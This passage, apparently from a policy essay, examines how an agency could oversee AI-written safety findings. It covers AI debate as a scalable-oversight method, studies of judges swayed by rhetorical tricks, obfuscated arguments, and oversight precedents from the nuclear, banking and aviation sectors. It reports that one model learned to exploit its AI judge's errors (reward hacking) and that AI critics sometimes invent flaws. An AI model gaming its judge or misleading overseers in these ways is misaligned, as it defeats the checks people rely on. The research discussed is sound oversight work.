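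Measuring is feasible here because errors are common. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, argues that it is not feasible for software that must almost never fail. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 runs and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in 100 million runs. By the rule of three, supporting that figure would take 300 million runs without a joint failure.

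### Using a disagreement without knowing who is right

When two systems give incompatible answers, staff can tell without any expertise that at least one is wrong. The agency has to decide beforehand what counts as a difference, since one system may report 0.00100 and the other 0.00103. It must also make sure that both systems answered the same question, because an intake figure for adults and one for infants can differ and both be right.

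Disagreements also show where to spend specialists' time. In the worked example with repeated mistakes, the original system is wrong on 400 of the 800 disputed findings, while a random sample of 800 findings would contain about 80 errors. But a specialist who checked only the disputed findings would miss the 600 errors on which the systems agree, so the agency would still need to sample the undisputed findings.

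Sometimes an institution can act safely before it knows which of two conflicting results is right. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and switched the signals to red if they differed. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart, which was acceptable because the crew could fly and land without it. The agency could keep the coating off the market until somebody resolves the dispute, since food companies have other packaging. A drug regulator has a harder choice, because patients may be waiting for the drug.

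When the two analyses disagree, the agency can first look for the step where they diverge. Knight and Leveson's programs each had to report 241 intermediate and final results for every case, so that a comparison could show which condition a program had gotten wrong. If one system gives an intake of 0.001 and the other 0.0001, a clerk who can see every step may find that one divided by a body weight of 60 and the other by 600. The clerk can look up the correct body weight without being able to judge the toxicology. An agency should require both systems to show their working in a form that staff can compare line by line.

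Other disputes depend on a fact that neither analysis contains. If one system predicts that the substance will pass readily into oil and the other doesn't, the hot-oil test will settle the dispute. Having a third AI system break the tie would be cheaper, but it could share the misconception of the system that is wrong.

Disputes about judgement may need outside reviewers who don't know what result either side wants. The FDA called for the withdrawal of Tavneos, Amgen's drug for a rare inflammatory disease, after linking it to patient deaths. Amgen responded by asking researchers at the Duke Clinical Research Institute to judge the data from its main trial again without knowing which patients had received the drug, according to BioSpace's *Amgen shores up Tavneos’ FDA defense with Duke data analysis*. This blinding removes one source of bias, but the new review would be more convincing if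 the FDA and Amgen had chosen the researchers together.

Someone with authority may have to decide while experts still disagree. Biogen stopped two large trials of its Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm early, and one had a positive result while the other failed. Endpoints News' *'Biased and misleading'* reports that the FDA approved the drug despite its own statisticians' dissent. The statisticians' re-analysis didn't settle the question, but it left a written objection, which the FDA published so that outsiders could judge the decision. Two AI systems that made the same mistake about Aduhelm would have left no such objection.

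## Can a less able judge find the truth by hearing AI systems argue?

When two analyses disagree, staff who can't do the work know that at least one is wrong, but not which. In a debate, the two AI systems have to attack each other's answers, so staff who couldn't check a whole analysis may be able to check the point under attack.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, systems that practise against each other should learn that being honest is the best way to win.

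"AI safety via debate" gives the example of somebody asking where to go on holiday, with one system arguing for Alaska and the other for Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller may not have thought of the passport, but knows whether two weeks is soon enough. The systems never list everything good and bad about each place, because each has to answer the other's last point or lose.

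### How a long dispute shrinks to one figure

Suppose the AI system that wrote the coating evaluation claims that an adult swallows a total of 0.06 milligrams of a substance a day from 1,024 foods. An opposing system claims that the total is higher. The judge doesn't have time to check all 1,024 figures, so the first system has to give one subtotal for foods 1 to 512 and another for foods 513 to 1,024. The judge confirms that the two add up to 0.06.

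If the total is too low, at least one subtotal must also be too low, and the opponent names it. The first system then splits that half in two, and the opponent again names the half that is wrong. After ten rounds the two systems disagree about a single food, perhaps olive oil. The judge looks up how much of it people eat and how much of the substance the laboratory found in it. The judge has done ten additions and checked one food. If the first system's figures are all correct, the opponent can't win, because the judge will find a correct figure whichever halves the opponent names.

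Irving and colleagues describe this procedure for counting prime numbers, and they derive a general result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they need. Without an opponent, a system succeeds if it can find some answer *x* to a question *q* that the judge accepts, as with a finished sudoku. With an opponent who may raise any objection *y*, the answer has to survive all of them. If *H* is the judge's verdict, with 1 meaning that the judge accepts the answer, the system needs

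∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

which means "there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, the judge accepts". Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". With perfect players and enough rounds, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computer took. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since real AI systems and human judges are not perfect.

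They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that could identify a digit from six random pixels 59.4 per cent of the time. When an honest player and a lying player took turns choosing the pixels, the judge sided with the honest one 88.9 per cent of the time. The liar had to name one false digit in advance. Without that rule, it did so 74.4 per cent of the time.

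Neither player could lie about the pixels. Irving and colleagues think debate works only if the evidence players reveal can't be false. They compare debate without such evidence to arguing about whether a coin landed heads when nobody shows the coin.

### One adviser or two

Most experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The experimenters usually pick the consultant's answer at random, so it is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one AI model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy. It cites earlier trials with human consultants, in which many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

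Consultancy is an easy method to beat in these experiments because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, while an agency's AI system should be wrong far less often. A judge who believed every consultant would score 50 per cent in the experiment, but 90 per cent with a system that was right nine times in ten, and debate would have to beat that higher score to be worth using. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues concede in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) that consultancy is probably a weak comparison for this reason.

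The best-known early success is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), in which AI systems argued over questions about stories that the judges could not see. Human judges answered 88 per cent of questions correctly after debates, against 60 per cent without them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that in early experiments of this kind, the judge could see only short, verified quotations that the debaters chose. The debaters were therefore supplying facts that the judge lacked but that anyone could understand.

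A regulator's reviewer usually has the documents but lacks the ability to interpret them. Kenton and colleagues came closer to that situation by having weaker AI models judge debates between stronger ones, on tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy, but whether it beat having the judge answer alone depended on the task. Researchers at New York University came closer still with a trial in which people who couldn't program judged arguments about code, but they abandoned it.

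### Judges with opinions of their own

Irving and colleagues worried that no argument would persuade a judge who already believes the wrong answer, because people tend to rate arguments by whether they like the conclusion.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics. Each person judged several claims true or false before and after hearing from AI systems that could cite reference sources. In debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides and the judge could question both.

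| Judges | Correct before debate | After debate | Correct before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. Rahman and colleagues highlight advantages of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, but these are differences between final scores after debate and after consultancy. Much of the 15.2-point difference arose because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate, and the 4.7-point difference could be due to chance.

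Consultants persuaded judges of both right and wrong answers. Judges who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one in about three-quarters of the 83 sessions where the consultant argued for it. Judges who started with the right answer abandoned it in about half of the 140 sessions where the consultant argued for the wrong one. When an official questions a single AI system, convincing replies are therefore weaker evidence that its answer is right than they seem.

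Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after debates than after consultancy. Their Brier score, a measure of this match on which lower is better, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy. Debate therefore prevented a good deal of overconfidence, but the judges' confidence was still only slightly more informative than always claiming 50 per cent, which scores 0.25.

### When the judge can see everything

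*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy without hiding any of the problem from the judge. A strong AI model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the debates, a second copy of the strong model acted as critic and could agree or disagree with the answer. In the consultancies, the strong model defended the answer it had chosen, which is a fairer comparison than making it defend a random one.

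Debate improved the judge's score in three of five model pairings, by 7 to 16 points. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge who approved everything would score badly. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong answers. In those three pairings, the share of wrong answers the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of right answers it rejected hardly changed.

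Debate made no difference in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked less. In a reviewed sample of correct verdicts, one of these judges worked through the answer itself 67 to 82 per cent of the time without a critic and 16 to 31 per cent of the time with one. In the remaining cases with a critic, it mostly summarised what the critic had written.

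In all five pairings, the strong model was better at judging answers than at producing them. It solved 60 to 74 per cent of the problems but judged 76 to 91 per cent of the answers correctly. Debate worked in only three of the pairings, so this advantage did not guarantee success. In those three, the judge's score after debate was within 3 points of the critic's own, which suggests that the judge added little. An agency that copied the arrangement would rely more on the critic's ability than on its official's.

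Five pairings are too few to prove a rule, as Elasky and colleagues say. Each judge also came from the same family of models as its debaters, so they may have made the same mistakes. Earlier work they cite compared four kinds of oversight game. Debate worked best for a given difference in ability, but every kind succeeded less often as the supervised system's lead in ability grew.

Debate may also make systems less likely to learn to please their reviewers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained on a weaker AI judge's verdicts on mathematics soon learned to exploit the judge's errors. When the researchers trained it through debate instead, the judge stayed accurate throughout. They warn that without limits on the debaters, the one acting as critic may learn to exploit the judge too.

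### Two studies from October 2026

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public about scientific and technological developments that few of them would know well. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic.

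Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after debate (from 38 to 53 of 92 people) and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent after consultancy. The gain from debate is unlikely to be luck, but 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than tossing a coin. The two groups' final scores differ by about nine points, which could be chance in groups of this size. The study is therefore better evidence that debate improves the accuracy of mistaken people than that it raises their accuracy above chance.

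After debate, people's judgements were right 61 per cent of the time overall, and 74 per cent of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found the opposite about confidence. They had 369 people read AI debates about who was to blame in one of four detective stories, with one system accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a persuasive trick, such as extra detail, professional-sounding jargon, fallacious reasoning, or organising everything around its own opening account.

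On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them, with a plausible range of 3 to 14 points. The people who reported the most confidence were right less than half the time. Only 30 per cent of those who read a debate with a trick correctly identified which side was using it. They were less likely to vote for that side, but no better at identifying it. Experience of judging debates did not reliably protect people from the tricks.

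Participants were right 63 per cent of the time when the side with the truth spoke first, and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues read this as an advantage for the first speaker, but the difference could also come from some stories being harder than others, because each story had a fixed speaking order, with the truth first in two stories and second in the other two. Combining the two figures gives an overall accuracy of about 52 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing between the two suspects.

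### Why the results differ

In the two October studies, Carro and colleagues compared people's answers before and after a debate, while Liu and colleagues compared debates with and without tricks. Liu's study had no group that judged the stories without a debate, so it can't show whether debate helps. Debate could improve people's answers and still give a skilful liar an advantage.

The detective stories were also a harder test because participants never saw the story itself, only the two systems' accounts of it. For each story, Liu and colleagues had chosen the innocent suspect whom readers most often suspected, and they kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI models. These choices probably made the tricks look stronger than ordinary rhetoric would be, although a system trained to win debates would learn whatever tricks worked.

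The two studies may disagree about confidence because they used different topics. Someone reading about a real technology can check a claim against other things they know, so feeling sure is some evidence of being right. A reader of a mystery about a missing briefcase has no outside knowledge to use, so their confidence may mainly reflect how neatly one account fits together. This is a guess, since neither study tested it.

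Most of the weaker AI judges in Carro and colleagues' study already knew the right answers when no belief had been instilled in them beforehand. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, a drop that could be chance, while GPT-5.2's rose from 84.9 to 90.4. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information that the judge lacks. That also fits the results from Khan and colleagues' study, where the stories were hidden from the judge, and from Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings, which had better critics.

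*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also provides direct evidence against the claim that lying is harder. It reports that when people were unsure of an answer, AI models arguing for a falsehood persuaded them as well as models arguing for the truth. Falsehood did relatively worse only when people were already confident of the right answer. An official who can't judge a finding will usually be unsure, so the truth may have the least advantage where the agency needs it. An opponent in a debate could restore some of that advantage, but only if the official can tell which objection is sound.

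### Flaws that nobody can find

Halving the list of foods worked because the opponent could always identify the wrong half. Sometimes an opponent might detect that an argument contains a mistake but be unable to find it. AI safety researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

Suppose a dishonest system claims that the product of two 1,000-digit primes is itself prime. It divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. A computer can quickly test whether a number is prime, so the opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false. But finding which one would mean narrowing down the factors, which nobody can do in a reasonable time, so an opponent that may challenge only one range has to guess.

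Here the judge could run the test too and ignore the argument. Most fields have no such test, and the judge can't reject every long argument in which the opponent finds no flaw, because honest long arguments look the same. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) treat obfuscated arguments as the main reason a debate might not reach the answer that a full examination would.

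*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers a possible reply. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. Its opponent, the estimator, gives a probability for each smaller claim instead of having to find the false one. The prover then has to say which probability is wrong and whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

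Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that must all be true, and the estimator gives each a probability of 99.9 per cent. If the steps are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The estimator can therefore doubt the conclusion without identifying a faulty step. A prover who doesn't know where the fault lies can't show that any of the estimates is badly wrong.

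An honest prover can rebut an estimator's doubts if its argument is short. If the argument has four steps and the estimator thinks the whole is 37 per cent likely, it must rate the steps at about 78 per cent on average, and the prover can pick one and show that it is practically certain. If the argument has 1,000 sound steps, the estimator can reach the same 37 per cent by underrating each step by only a tenth of a percentage point, which is hard for the prover to expose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee therefore requires what they call stability, which roughly means that the conclusion must not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. Many real arguments may not meet that condition.

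An agency might encounter such an argument in a computer model of how the body absorbs the substance from the coating. If the model predicts a tenth of the concentration that doctors measured in volunteers' blood, something in it is wrong, but perhaps neither system can identify which of its thousand assumptions are at fault. The agency can still refuse to rely on the model, though the model would have looked sound if nobody had taken the blood samples.

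### Who would argue against the finding?

A company that wants approval will pay for an AI system that argues for its product. Its customers won't know that they need an opposing system, so the agency would have to pay for one. If the agency's own AI system wrote the finding, the office that relies on that system should not choose the opponent, because the office has an interest in the opponent losing. The opponent also should not be a copy of the same system, because the copy may share its errors.

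The agency could pay the opponent's supplier for each error that a document, a laboratory test or an outside specialist confirms, and pay more for errors that could cause serious harm. A flat fee for each objection would reward long lists of trivial ones. The opponent should also be free to agree with a finding, as in Irving and colleagues' rules and Elasky and colleagues' experiment, because a system that has to attack every finding will raise false objections to the correct ones.

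The judge needs to be able to settle the last step of the dispute, even if they couldn't write the evaluation themselves.

| Kind of error | What the opposing system could point to | What the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | The laboratory has no record of the rat study. | Access to a library and the laboratory's records |
| Wrong calculation | One step divides by 600 instead of 60. | Arithmetic |
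| Unsuitable method | Similar substances pass into oil far more readily than into water. | Some chemistry, or the power to order a test in oil |
| Omission | A compound forms when the coating overheats. | A laboratory that can heat the coating and look for the compound |
| Bad judgement of weight | Forty findings depend on a single measurement. | An informed view of how much that measurement is worth |

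Debate helps most when an answer leaves something out. Once an opposing system had named the oven compound, any reviewer could order a test for it, but that system would have to know about the compound.

Debate helps least when the error lies in how evidence is weighed. Irving and colleagues' rules let a system win by finding a flaw in any one of its opponent's arguments. That is fair when the conclusion depends on every argument, but not when forty weak findings support it together. Irving and colleagues suggest that systems state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack only overconfidence, but they acknowledge that people often judge such arguments badly.

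Sometimes nobody knows the answer. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a system that says it doesn't know and can justify saying so. Such an answer would often be useful to a regulator, since a company normally has to show that its product is safe.

Liu and colleagues' results suggest some simple precautions. The agency could limit the length of each statement, ban unexplained jargon, have software confirm every quotation, and vary which side judges hear first. Carro and colleagues' results suggest having several judges vote. When they combined individual participants' answers into group votes, accuracy rose from 43.1 per cent before debate to 62.5 per cent after it. Group discussion of the debate brought no further gain. Among AI judges, discussion helped panels of seven that mixed different models, but not panels of copies of one model.

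Even with precautions, the agency would have to test the arrangement on settled findings to see whether the judges' verdicts were right more often than the AI system's own answers.

### One critic and a human reader

In a simpler arrangement without rebuttals, one AI system writes the finding, another writes a criticism, and a person reads both. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, nearly all the benefit of debate came from the critic's opening statement. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict in 94 to 99 per cent of cases whether or not it also saw the rebuttals.

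Those judges were AI models that could check code and puzzles for themselves. Elasky and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which AI-written criticism helped people find flaws in summaries and computer programs. Larger models wrote better criticism, though their own work was harder to criticise. The critics sometimes invented problems. A reader who can check the text or run the program will spot these, but one who can't judge liver data may not. The other system's reply might help such a reader, but none of these experiments tested that. There is some reason to doubt it, since the people in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment who read an AI-written argument for each answer did no better than the model alone.

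Suppose 100 of the 10,000 findings are wrong. A critic objects to 70 of those and mistakenly objects to 5 per cent of the 9,900 correct ones, making 565 objections in total. If staff who couldn't judge the objections upheld half of them at random, they would correct about 35 errors and overturn about 248 correct findings, making the evaluation less accurate.

Sending all 565 disputed findings to the toxicologist at $600 each would cost the agency $339,000, against $6 million for checking everything. The critic would have saved most of the cost, and no one on staff would have had to decide whether it was right. But it would have missed 30 wrong findings, so the agency would still need to check a sample of the findings that the critic passed.

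## How have institutions supervised specialist work they could not do?

Nuclear operators, banks and aviation authorities have long used specialist work that their own staff could not have produced. An agency does the same when it sends disputed findings to an outside toxicologist. Besides deciding which experts to trust, which was Goldman's problem, these institutions made rules about how much the buyer must understand and who may object.

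### The intelligent customer

A company that runs a nuclear site in Britain may hire contractors to write its *safety case*, the documented argument that the plant is safe, but the company remains responsible for safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects it to be an *intelligent customer*. ONR's guide for its inspectors, *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), defines this as an organisation's capability "to understand where and when work is needed", to specify it and set suitable standards for it, to "supervise and control" it, and to "review, evaluate and accept the work carried out on its behalf".

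ONR accepts that a company can meet this standard even if its staff do not know enough to do the detailed analysis. But if contractors write its safety case, the company must be able to confirm that they are qualified, follow a suitable method and use the right data and assumptions. Its staff must understand the limits of the analysis, challenge it, and be able to present the arguments to the regulator themselves.

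A reviewer who met this standard could have caught the water test in the coating evaluation but might still miss a subtle mistake in a model of how the body absorbs the substance.

ONR also expects a company that relies on a single specialist firm for essential safety work to justify that choice and plan for losing the firm. When a company builds a new plant, the designer may at first know far more about it than the company does. ONR expects the company's own expertise to grow, and the designer's role to shrink, as the plant gets closer to operating.

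ONR cites four cases as reasons for caution: the construction of reactors at Flamanville in France and Olkiluoto in Finland, the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield oil depot and the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. It considers decisions about contractors a direct cause of trouble in these and other cases. The cases are good reasons to want the rule, but they don't show how well it works, because ONR doesn't compare companies that met the standard with companies that didn't.

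ONR's inspectors don't repeat the contractor's analysis either. They ask the company to explain how it wrote the specification, why it chose the contractor and how it decided that the result was good enough. An inspector can learn a lot from a bad explanation but less from a good one, since the company could have rehearsed it.

### Effective challenge in banks

Banks use statistical models to estimate losses and manage risk. American supervisors could hardly rebuild every model at every bank, so they have asked whether competent people have seriously tried to find fault with each important one. Their 2011 guidance called this *effective challenge*.

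In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank supervisors replaced that guidance but kept the idea. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), challengers need the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence" to get it changed. A challenger whose bonus depends on the model, for example, may keep quiet about its faults.

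Challengers don't always have to understand a model's theory. The Federal Reserve accepts that it may be more practical to compare some models' results with those of other models, and it expects banks to compare predictions with what happened. If a model predicts that 200 of 10,000 borrowers will default within a year and 320 do, something is probably wrong, even if nobody at the bank can say what. Banks can often make this comparison within a year or two, whereas the agency might wait decades to learn whether the coating causes liver disease.

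The Federal Reserve also warns that several models can fail at once if they share an assumption or a data source, which is the same problem as in the ten rat studies.

The new guidance is less demanding than the old. The 2011 version dealt in detail with separate reporting lines, pay, and explicit authority to challenge a model's developers, and the new one covers them much more briefly, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance is also not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

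The Federal Reserve bases the change on fifteen years of supervisory experience and industry comments, but it doesn't report how many faulty models challengers caught in that time, so it is hard to tell whether the detailed rules prevented losses or mainly produced paperwork.

The guidance covers older kinds of AI but not generative AI or AI agents, which the Federal Reserve calls "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks have to decide for themselves how to control these systems, which an opinion article in American Banker criticizes. An agency that wanted to use effective challenge on an AI system that writes findings would have to adapt the guidance on its own.

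### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether an aircraft design is safe to fly, but it delegates much of the checking to manufacturers. Some Boeing employees checked Boeing's designs on the FAA's behalf, and a Boeing vice-president led the group.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some situations. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. A fault in a single sensor could trigger it at the wrong time. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

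The House Transportation Committee's report on its 18-month inquiry, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blamed the 737 MAX crashes on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee found that the FAA's oversight of the MCAS flight-control software was fragmented and that Boeing's chief engineer on the project had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. FAA officials didn't fully understand the design either.

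Part of the reason was that Boeing kept things from them, and officials cannot ask good questions about a system until they know it exists. According to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020), the committee criticised Boeing for withholding crucial information from the FAA and airlines and for concealing the existence of MCAS from pilots.

Better information alone might not have been enough. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) reports the committee's finding that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), the committee also blamed "conflicted representation", meaning that the people who represented the FAA inside Boeing had competing loyalties. In the bank supervisors' terms,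 the FAA's experts lacked standing and its representatives at Boeing lacked independence.

After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have more than 15 fatal crashes over its life of about 45 years, or about one every three years, if nobody changed MCAS, Good Morning America reported. Although its analysts had recognised the danger, the FAA did not ground the aircraft, and a second one crashed less than five months after the first.

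Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, so it isn't neutral. Delegation also can't be the whole explanation, since the FAA had delegated such work for years while flying became much safer. But the committee had a strong reply to Boeing and the FAA, which had both suggested that the certification followed the FAA's rules. It said that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, something was wrong with the rules. The agency could make the same mistake if it had a program check all 10,000 findings against its regulations and treated a pass as proof that the coating was safe.

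### A committee that reviews the reviewers

Besides running confirmatory calculations, the NRC gets a second opinion on its own work from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a group of up to 15 outside experts who report directly to the NRC's commissioners. If the committee recommends a change, the NRC's staff must publish a response, and the commissioners settle any disagreement.

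The ACRS once had much less influence. *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026) describes how a group of utilities applied in 1956 to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Michigan. In an internal report, the ACRS advised the NRC's predecessor that the application didn't contain enough information to show the reactor would be safe, but the agency issued a conditional permit. In 1957 Congress wrote the committee into law and required it to review every application for a commercial reactor and publish its reports unless they were classified.

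The ACRS's reviews soon led to changes in some designs. In 1959 it would not accept a new type of reactor at Piqua, Ohio, without a stronger containment system, and the applicant agreed to add one. In 1964 it raised the concern that an accident could eject a control rod from the reactor at Connecticut Yankee, and this led to design changes in large reactors. These are the committee's successes, and nobody can count the faults it missed that never caused an accident.

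At the NRC's *Meeting with Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2026), the committee's chairman, Gregory Halnon, said the committee looks for gaps in what the staff and applicants understand, and for flawed or incomplete data. It doesn't repeat the staff's check against the regulations. Members start with the functions that keep any reactor safe and ask how the design performs them, then look closely at new fuels, coolants, materials and parts. They also examine how close a design comes to its limits. If fuel must stay below 1,000 degrees, predictions of 700 and 990 both comply, but the second leaves little room for error. A review of this kind might have drawn attention to MCAS, a new feature on an old aircraft, if Boeing had described it fully.

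### The Long Mott review

In November 2026 the NRC approved construction of the Long Mott plant, four helium-cooled reactors designed by X-energy for a Dow chemical site in Texas. It was the first construction permit for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years, according to Chemical Processing's *Dow's Texas Nuclear Project Receives NRC Construction Permit*. Probably nobody on the NRC's staff had reviewed a construction application for this type of reactor before.

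The ACRS spread its work over more than a year. The NRC's *ACRS 2025 Letter Reports* lists a July 2025 letter about X-energy's method for estimating how much radioactive material an accident would release. According to NRC minutes, the member leading the Long Mott review met the staff in March 2026, while the staff were still doing their own review. A subcommittee met on 15 September, and the full committee reported on 16 October. In the NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation Related to the Long Mott Energy, LLC, Construction Permit* (2026), the staff write that the ACRS independently reviewed the "unique, novel, and noteworthy topics" that affected the safety case. The NRC issued the permit 24 days after the committee's report.

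The ACRS could therefore concentrate on the subjects where the staff were likely to have the least experience. It could not repeat the whole evaluation, which also covers floods, tsunamis, nearby explosions and dozens of other hazards, so any mistake the staff made in the routine parts would probably have gone uncorrected.

The staff also approved only a preliminary design. The committee's vice-chairman, Dave Petti, told the commissioners in June that many recent construction applications lack detailed analyses, which leaves more to check when the company applies to operate the plant. Long Mott still needs an operating licence, and Dow expects to start it up in the early 2030s. Nobody can yet say whether the reviewers missed anything important. According to Port Lavaca Wave's *NRC approves construction permit for X-energy and Dow project*, the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, emphasised that the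 agency had kept to its 18-month schedule, which is evidence only of the review's speed.

The committee also does less than it used to. An executive order of May 2025 required it to cut its work to the legal minimum and consider only "truly novel and noteworthy" licensing issues, as PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Safety Panel Trims Agenda After New Order* explains. Halnon said every member used to read a document before the committee decided whether to review it. Now one member with the right expertise reads it and makes a recommendation. This saves a lot of time, but if that member wrongly considers a document routine, the others may never read it.

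Bowen and colleagues, one of whom used to chair the NRC, doubt that the committee was ever a large cause of delay. They calculate that its past reviews took 3 to 11 per cent of the time needed to license a new reactor, which would be about two weeks to two months on an 18-month schedule. They would let the committee decide whether to review designs that the NRC has already approved. They also think its independence helps protect the NRC from political influence.

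### Does an AI supplier meet the same conditions?

None of these overseers could have done all the work they supervised, and they relied on other safeguards. The comparison with AI below is inference, except for the points credited to the Federal Reserve and American Banker.

| Safeguard | Example from before AI | What an AI supplier or tool provides |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | A British nuclear company stays responsible for its contractors' work. | The agency stays responsible. The supplier's share depends on the contract and the courts. |
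| Reputation | A contractor who does poor work may lose the next contract. | The supplier has a reputation, but one bad finding will hardly affect it. |
| Rival experts | The ACRS questions the NRC staff's review. | A second AI system is easy to get but may make the same mistakes. |
| Records | Contractors must give the nuclear company the documents that the contract specifies. | A tool can log every step, but the supplier may keep its methods secret. |
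| Staff who have done similar work | The FAA had technical experts of its own. | Nothing |

Liability and reputation are weaker safeguards than they seem. Boeing had a lot to lose on both counts, but it was under immediate pressure to compete with a new Airbus model, while the consequences of a bad design would come later, if at all. An AI supplier racing to release its next model is in a similar position, and the AI system itself has no money or professional licence to lose.

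Courts may make suppliers more careful. American Banker cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025. It also found large gaps in what standard insurance policies cover. Most of the growth in lawsuits may come from wider use of AI, and a lawsuit doesn't always make the supplier pay. An agency should assume that it will be blamed for a wrong approval, much as a nuclear company is blamed for its contractor's mistake.

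A single error also threatens a supplier's reputation less when the supplier does a great deal of work. One scandal could ruin a toxicologist who signs twenty safety evaluations in a career. If an AI system writes a million findings for hundreds of customers and 1 per cent are wrong, a mistake about the coating is one of 10,000, and the supplier may never hear of it. An error that affected many customers would do more damage, so the supplier has a stronger reason to fix common errors than rare ones.

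Rival experts are the easiest safeguard to expand with AI, because an AI critic can reread a whole licensing application and a committee of fifteen people can't. But AI systems from different companies often choose the same wrong answer. People on an outside committee can share misconceptions too, but the NRC can choose members from different fields, and it knows where they trained and worked. An agency usually knows much less about why two AI systems resemble each other.

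AI could improve on human specialists most in keeping records. An agency could require its AI tool to save every source it opened, every calculation it ran and the version of the system it used. Few human consultants keep records this complete. But the Federal Reserve notes that banks may not receive the code, data or methods behind a product they buy from a vendor, though it still expects them to validate the product. A log of what an AI system did may also not show why the system did it.

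The ACRS has had trouble with both kinds of gap. Petti recalled an applicant that classed so much of its material as proprietary that, during a public meeting, committee members had to go and view it on a screen and could not discuss it. Other applicants explained an important choice at a meeting but never in the written application, so members had to search the transcript for the explanation. The agency would do best to settle the supplier's disclosure duties before it signs the contract, while it can still choose another supplier.

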